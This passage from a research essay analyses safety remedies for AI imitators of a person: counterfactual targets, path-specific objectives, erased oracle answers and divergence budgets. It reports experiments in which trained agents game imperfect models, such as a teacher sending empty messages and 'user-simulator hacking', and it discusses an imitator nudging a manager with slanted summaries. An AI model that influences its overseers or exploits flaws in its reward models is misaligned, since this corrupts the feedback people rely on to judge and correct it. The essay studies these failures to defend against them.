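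A wrong likelihood can also fail in the other direction. If designers allow for very strong influence, the imitator will treat almost any later answer as worthless. A manager who finds a real mistake in the model and tries to correct it may then have no effect.

### What the person would have said

Counterfactual learning replaces the past person with the person as they would be today if the system had followed a harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its standard, as with the frozen snapshot. If the instruction refers to whatever reward someone will write there in an hour, the agent can write its own, as with the live target. In the counterfactual version, the instruction refers to the reward someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent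 on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

For an imitator, the third gives the objective

Σ L(q_t, π_θ̃t)

where θ̃t is the state of mind the person would have been in at step t under the harmless policy. If the manager would have come to approve 75% of requests anyway, the target rises to 75%, while the slanted summaries that took the real manager to 95% leave it alone.

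Everitt and colleagues' algorithm for reward functions carries over in three steps:

1. The agent predicts what will happen, including how the person will respond, if it follows a proposed policy.
2. From that predicted history it infers the hidden facts about the person, then simulates how the same person would have developed under the harmless policy.
3. It scores the proposed policy's real consequences by the standard of the simulated person.

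Designers don't have to specify how the imitator's influence distorts answers if the system can learn the causes of people's behaviour from experience and those causes work the same way with and without that influence. This replaces an assumed likelihood with an assumption about cause and effect. Designers can test that assumption on groups by watching people who never use the imitator, but they can't test it on any one manager.

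Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld shows another weakness, which is that the choice of harmless policy determines whose answer counts as correct. Whenever the parents disagreed, the counterfactual agent scored well on a measure that treated the mother's answer as correct. Her answer was the standard only because the researchers had chosen a harmless policy that walked straight to her. If the policy had walked to the father, his answer would have been the standard. An imitator's designers face the same choice when they decide whether the harmless policy shows the manager no drafts, plain summaries or a human assistant's drafts. Each policy would have produced a somewhat different manager.

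The counterfactual person also does not know what the real one learns through the system. If the imitator's accurate summaries lead the manager to discover that a supplier is padding invoices, the manager may become stricter for good reason. The counterfactual manager, who never saw those summaries, would still be lenient, and so would the target, unless designers included the discovery in the situation x.

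Unlike a planner scored by its present model, both direct and counterfactual learners can plan for what they may learn later. Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to keep this advantage while letting people intervene. The agent plans with its current learning process and ignores the possibility that someone will change that process, so it has no reason to resist the change. If the learning causes trouble, people can replace it with a process that always returns the present reward function.

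### Scoring actions as if they had not changed the person

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues propose, apply the counterfactual to each action. Designers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose. For an imitator, this is the person's state of mind. The agent then chooses the action a that maximises

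U(a, Z_ā)

where U is its total score and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed under a default action, ā. The action can affect the score in every way except through the person.

This would remove the reward for driving away borderline claims, which remains when the target is only frozen. The imitator would calculate its score as if the manager's confidence in it had developed normally and those claims had kept arriving.

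Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate how the person would have developed without the influence. Designers can simulate the person under a trusted policy, use a rule for how similar people usually change, or hold the person's state fixed. Farquhar and colleagues treat counterfactual reward functions as a case of simulation and a frozen preference model as a case of holding the state fixed, so these remedies differ partly in what they substitute for the influenced person.

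In the paper's first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path. But when the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path.

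The researchers regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to what has happened without having aimed to cause it. In imitation, however, it also lets influence back in. If the baseline restarts from the person's current state at each decision, then after an accidental drift from 60% to 95%, the next baseline starts at 95%. Designers can prevent this by keeping the original starting point, but they must then simulate an ever longer alternative history.

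In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, because they removed only the part that the incentive had caused. The simulation also makes users more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly.

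Outside a simulation, path-specific effects like these are also hard to measure. Experiments alone can identify them only one step ahead, so estimating later effects requires further assumptions about cause and effect. Designers must also observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when it consists of someone's beliefs.

### Withholding some of the system's output

A different remedy gets clean answers by sometimes hiding what the system says. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply it to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The oracle's reward is

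I × S(F, o)

where o is its answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper score, and I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read earns nothing. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast became public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on public ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if no forecast became public.

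Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a version by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that is already a form of imitation. Each time the system is about to act, there is a very small chance that it consults a person. Otherwise it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that the two proposals share a method. The system keeps learning from a random sample of cases, and its output plays no part in producing the correct answers for them. Because the system can't tell in advance which cases will be sampled, it can't treat them differently from the rest.

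Suppose the manager decides a random 2% of requests without seeing the imitator's draft, and developers train and score the imitator only on those. With q for the drafts and a_t for the manager's decision on request t,

P(a_t | withheld, q_1, …, q_t) = P(a_t | withheld, q_1, …, q_t−1)

The draft for request t is removed, but all the earlier ones remain. If months of slanted summaries have raised the manager's approval rate to 95%, they will approve about 95% of the withheld requests too. Out of 5,000 requests, 100 will have been withheld, and the manager will have approved about 95 of them. Pooling these with the original 60 approvals out of 100 gives 77.5%, the same as before.

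Glickman and Sharot's experiment supports this concern. Participants gave a first answer to each set of faces before seeing the network's answer, and those first answers still moved towards the network's bias. Withholding an output protects against the effect of that output, but the influence in this experiment built up over many outputs.

Whether the imitator has a reason to build up such influence depends on how far into the future its objective extends. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle shuts down as soon as it has given an answer that people will read, so it can't gain from what they do next, but a planner that aims for a high total score over many requests can. Scoring only 2% of requests reduces the expected score lost by nudging and the expected score gained later in the same proportion, so the gain still makes up for the loss by the eleventh request afterwards. Commenters on the post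 about counterfactual oracles disagreed about whether training would produce such a planner. They also raised the contrast between gradient training and selection among systems that Krueger and colleagues tested.

Other systems can also undo the protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after erasing the first one's answer. The first oracle may predict this and describe a world in which people read the second answer. One commenter extends the point to groups that each run their own oracle. Each group hides its oracle's output at random times, but the other groups' outputs remain visible, so the oracles learn from one another's influence. Similarly, a manager who decides a request without the imitator's draft may still have a second assistant open on the screen. To prevent this, developers would have to hide the output of every such system at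 the same time.

Withholding answers also takes up the person's time. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the imagined world it uses for planning, so people can read every answer. This saves time, but the system gets no new observations of how people behave without it and has to rely on its own model of that behavior.

Designers could instead withhold all drafts for a long period, but that would help only as much as the influence wears off. If a third of the remaining effect faded each month, the manager's approval rate would fall from 95% to about 83% after one month and 70% after three. If the manager had come to regard 95% as the right standard, the rate might not fall at all.

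## What optimising against an imperfect model of a person does

A frozen model of the manager keeps the model's mistakes. These may be small on ordinary requests. If the model puts the manager's approval rate at 65% when it was really 60%, an imitator that copies the model has an extra average loss of 0.005 nats. Critics of fixed targets worry more about a system that searches for high-scoring outputs, because it can find unusual cases where the model is badly wrong. They also point out that matching a person can go wrong even when the model is accurate, if the imitator can't do what the person does.

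### When an exact match is impossible

*Against mimicry*, an essay by Paul Christiano on Arbital, describes a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the rest of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can fail in nearly the same way as the person.

Christiano argues that, by many natural measures, the robot matches the person best by failing every time. The table shows the calculation for two of these measures. The divergence here is the logarithm of the ratio between the robot's probability of doing something and the person's, averaged over what the robot does.

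| Robot's behaviour | Chance that robot and person do the same thing | Divergence from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 nats |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0.25% | Infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | Infinite |

A robot that always fails is also the hardest to tell apart from the person. The designers want the robot to stack slowly and succeed, but the person never stacks slowly, so these measures rate that behaviour as a very poor match.

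The logarithmic score is no better a guide, because it averages over what the person does and so assigns an infinite loss to any robot that never stacks the blocks in 3 seconds. If designers ignored fast stacking because the robot can't do it, the only remaining behaviour the robot could match would be failing, so it would again do best by always failing.

The problem arises with all three targets. Suppose the manager approves 95% of a certain kind of claim after phoning the hotel, and refuses the rest without phoning. An imitator that can't make calls but can check booking records might match the manager's behaviour best by refusing every claim.

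A living person can help by changing what they demonstrate. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano considers a program that learns to distinguish a human's play in a video game from a machine's, while the machine tries to pass for human. If the human sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to, the program may use star collecting to identify the human. The machine may then pursue stars and score few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human. Christiano suggests that the human find out what the program has learned, stop collecting stars, and keep scoring well in ways the machine can copy.

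The person who stacks blocks could similarly slow down to 10 seconds. This would make them easier to match, but they would do it because it serves their goal. Designers could take the snapshot after the person has adjusted, but they would need to know in advance what the imitator can't do.

Christiano's more general response is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well the system reproduces what the person intended, instead of matching behaviour directly. If a model of the person supplies that score, the system is rewarded for finding outputs that the model overrates.

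### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner writes the manager's replies to employees by generating several drafts and sending the one that the frozen model scores as most likely to have come from the manager. Suppose also that the real manager would have been equally likely to write any of the drafts, and that the model's log-probabilities contain random errors of about 1 nat.

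The winning draft is then the one with the largest error in its favour. With 10 drafts, the model overestimates the winner's log-probability by 1.5 nats on average, a factor of about 5 in probability. The average error grows to 2.5 nats (a factor of 12) with 100 drafts and 3.9 nats (a factor of 47) with 10,000. As the planner compares more drafts, its score keeps improving while its output gets further from the manager's.

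An imitator that picked drafts at random in proportion to the model's probabilities would be less vulnerable to the model's errors. It would still favour overrated drafts, but only by about 1 nat on average, however many drafts it had to choose from. The harm from these errors therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and how the imitator uses the model.

A living manager could read the winning draft and say they would never have written it, but nobody can show it to the past manager. Sealed answers to ordinary requests are unlikely to cover a draft that only an extensive search would produce. Designers could show the manager some strange drafts before taking the snapshot, but a more capable planner might later find different ones.

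### Staying close to an imitator

A common safeguard limits how far a planner may diverge from an imitator of a trusted person, with divergence measured in the same direction as in the block-stacking table. Taking an action to which the imitator assigns very low probability uses up much of the allowed divergence, and taking one to which it assigns zero probability makes the divergence infinite.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show why staying close to a learned imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose a manager never approves expense claims for alcohol, but a model fitted to limited data assigns a 0.5% probability to approval. A planner that approves 0.5% of them has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the manager.

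Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the trusted person and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every candidate model of the person, there is an altered version that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to a policy that scores highly on the planner's goal.
2. The altered program needs extra code to describe the event, the goal and how high the policy must score. If this takes 20 bits, the altered version starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
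3. Both versions make the same predictions until the event happens, so earlier data can't change their relative weights.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the high-scoring policy a probability of about one in a million. The planner can adopt that policy for a total of about 14 nats, however long it then continues.

The theorem therefore implies that whenever something simple happens for the first time, there may be a policy that scores nearly optimally while diverging only slightly from the imitator. The bound on this divergence doesn't depend on how safely the trusted person behaves or how far ahead the planner looks. The new law about heating costs could be such an event for the manager's imitator.

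More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so more data hardly increases the budget designers can safely allow.

No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so they also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher received more reward when a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. The teacher could diverge from what Mixtral would have written in that role by a total of only 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

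With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more of these replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't reliably get both sides to send empty messages, but it used most of its budget trying.

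Most of the penalty for staying silent came at the start, because once the transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral assigned higher probability to more of them. This resembles the lever game, in which an imitator treated its own guesses as expert advice.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that would occur in about one in 22,000 of the imitator's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. They had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts, and it rated Mixtral's own teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

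The results support the claim that a planner can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that the imitated people would rarely show. They don't test whether nearly optimal policies are themselves simple, which is also part of the theorem. The teacher was rewarded for sentiment, not imitation, so the experiment shows that an imitator is a weak limit on a planner. It doesn't show that training a system only to imitate would produce silent teachers.

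### Assistants trained on simulated users

Developers increasingly train assistants in conversations with simulated users, then deploy them with real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement carries over to real users. They trained copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on what people wrote in real conversations with chatbots.

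Language-model judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100. The researchers then had 283 people do writing tasks with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn.

| Simulator used in training | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | People's preference over the original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | Not applicable |
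| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant over the original. People did notice an improvement after training with the fine-tuned simulator, and they preferred that assistant to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

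This gives some support to fixed models. The fine-tuned simulator stayed the same while the assistant trained, and its errors didn't prevent a real improvement. A larger fine-tuned simulator also led to a better assistant on a benchmark of real requests, whereas a larger role-playing simulator produced no significant gain. But the assistants were small, the simulated conversations had at most five exchanges, and the simulator represented users in general, so the study doesn't show what a much stronger planner would do to a model of one person.

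*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) found a difference in the same direction without using reinforcement learning. It compared two customer-service agents fine-tuned on successful simulated conversations. One learned only from a standard simulator, while the other also learned from simulated users designed to be more like people. In 239 live chats with 36 participants, the first agent completed 29.5% of tasks and the second 36.4%. The rate of unwanted actions was 18.6% for the first and 10.2% for the second. If the chats were evenly divided between the agents, the difference in task success could easily be chance, though the difference in unwanted actions is stronger evidence. The human test didn't include the agent as it was before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether training on the standard simulator helped at all.

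Simulated users may mislead because they are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and less varied than the people, and they inflated the agent's success rate. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

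An agent can also earn rewards by learning the simulator's habits. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". An agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user earned higher rewards during training than one trained with a more varied user, but its real competence at the tasks declined. The agent trained with the varied user retained its competence better.

Existing checks may not detect such faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, such as ignoring the user's constraints or favouring one agent. Evaluation methods from four earlier studies detected at most six of them, and none detected the favouritism. Some combined scores were even higher for simulators that accepted broken work than for sound ones. A planner could exploit a simulator that accepts broken work.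 The researchers then developed a new set of tests, which detected all ten faults.

Training against a learned model can still produce results that experts value. In a chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) used a trained model of students to reward a tutor. Eight expert annotators rated this tutor above one with no reinforcement learning and one whose reward came from GPT-5.4 playing the student. They judged the explanations, though, not whether any student learned more from them.

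### Whether retraining closes the gap

One proposed remedy is to retrain the simulator as the assistant changes. Suh and colleagues argue that this could help because an assistant in training can steer conversations into situations that the simulator's data didn't cover, where the simulated user behaves unrealistically and the assistant can exploit the error. New conversations between people and the latest assistant would cover some of those situations. Suh and colleagues propose collecting them but didn't test the idea, so their comparison with real people can't show whether retraining closes the gap.

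A related experiment suggests that retraining a model on new preferences closes part of the gap between its scores and the preferences it is meant to predict. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. They used a much larger model in place of real people. In each of four rounds, they collected the larger model's preferences between the latest system's answers, retrained a small reward model on them, and trained the system to score highly on that reward model.

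In the first round, the larger model's average score for the system's answers eventually fell as the system kept optimising, dropping below zero once the system had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the average stayed above zero even at that distance when the system restarted from its original version each round. Pooling the preferences from every round worked best. The improvement between rounds began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method tested.

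Restarting each round from the original version of the system was the most reliable choice. Systems that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Correcting a model of the manager might therefore not correct an imitator that has already learned to exploit the model's mistakes.

The larger model's preferences stayed fixed, so every new answer reflected the same standard. A manager's new answers may reflect a different standard, because the imitator may have influenced them.

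### What the defences achieve

Defenders of fixed targets can reply that a system doesn't have to rely on its model everywhere. Its designers can train several models of the past person on the same record and lower the planner's score when the models disagree. This rewards the planner less for finding cases where only one of them is wrong.

The penalty for an action depends on how designers combine the models. Suppose nine out of ten models assign zero probability to the manager approving a claim for alcohol, and the tenth assigns 2%. The average is 0.2%, so a planner could approve the claim with a penalty of 6.2 nats, which is within the smaller budget in the teacher experiment. If designers instead use the lowest of the ten probabilities, which is zero, the penalty is infinite.

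Wolf and colleagues took reward models from successive rounds and tested both averaging their scores and using the lowest score. With small reward models, averaging was not clearly better than using the latest model alone. With models about twice as large, both methods improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooling all the data. Neither method helps if every model makes the same mistake, which is a particular danger when they all learn from one manager's record.

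Another defence limits how much the planner can optimise. In the teacher experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one in 82.3% of comparisons, so the tighter budget reduced the damage. But designers need to limit the total, not just the average per word. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without increasing the total budget, the 10-nat teacher stayed silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. A tight limit also gives up some of the benefit of a capable planner.

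Designers can also limit how long the planner relies on the model before it returns to real data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation from part of a real one and continuing for only a few turns. They tested a limited version by giving the role-playing simulator a real person's opening message, which raised the trained assistant's win rate against the original from 55.4% to 59.9% on the benchmark of real requests. Shorter simulations leave less time for errors to build up, but an assistant trained on them may not learn to ask questions whose benefit appears several turns later.

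The strongest theoretical guarantee comes from letting the system abstain. Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the planner's divergence from the cautious imitator described earlier, which asks for help when its leading models disagree. Because that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, as long as the person's true policy is among those models, any planner π satisfies

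D(π, cautious imitator) ≥ D(π, person)

so a planner within its budget of divergence from the imitator is also within that budget of divergence from the person. If the person would never do something, the planner can't do it at any finite cost. An ordinary Bayesian imitator doesn't provide this guarantee.

Nobody has tested this proposal with a language model, because researchers don't yet know how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues think several models might serve as a starting point, but are reluctant to rely on them where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

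An imitator that abstains also needs a fallback. It can take no action, which is safe for an expense claim that can wait but perhaps not for an urgent decision. Otherwise it has to ask the manager, whose current judgment is not the standard when the target is frozen.
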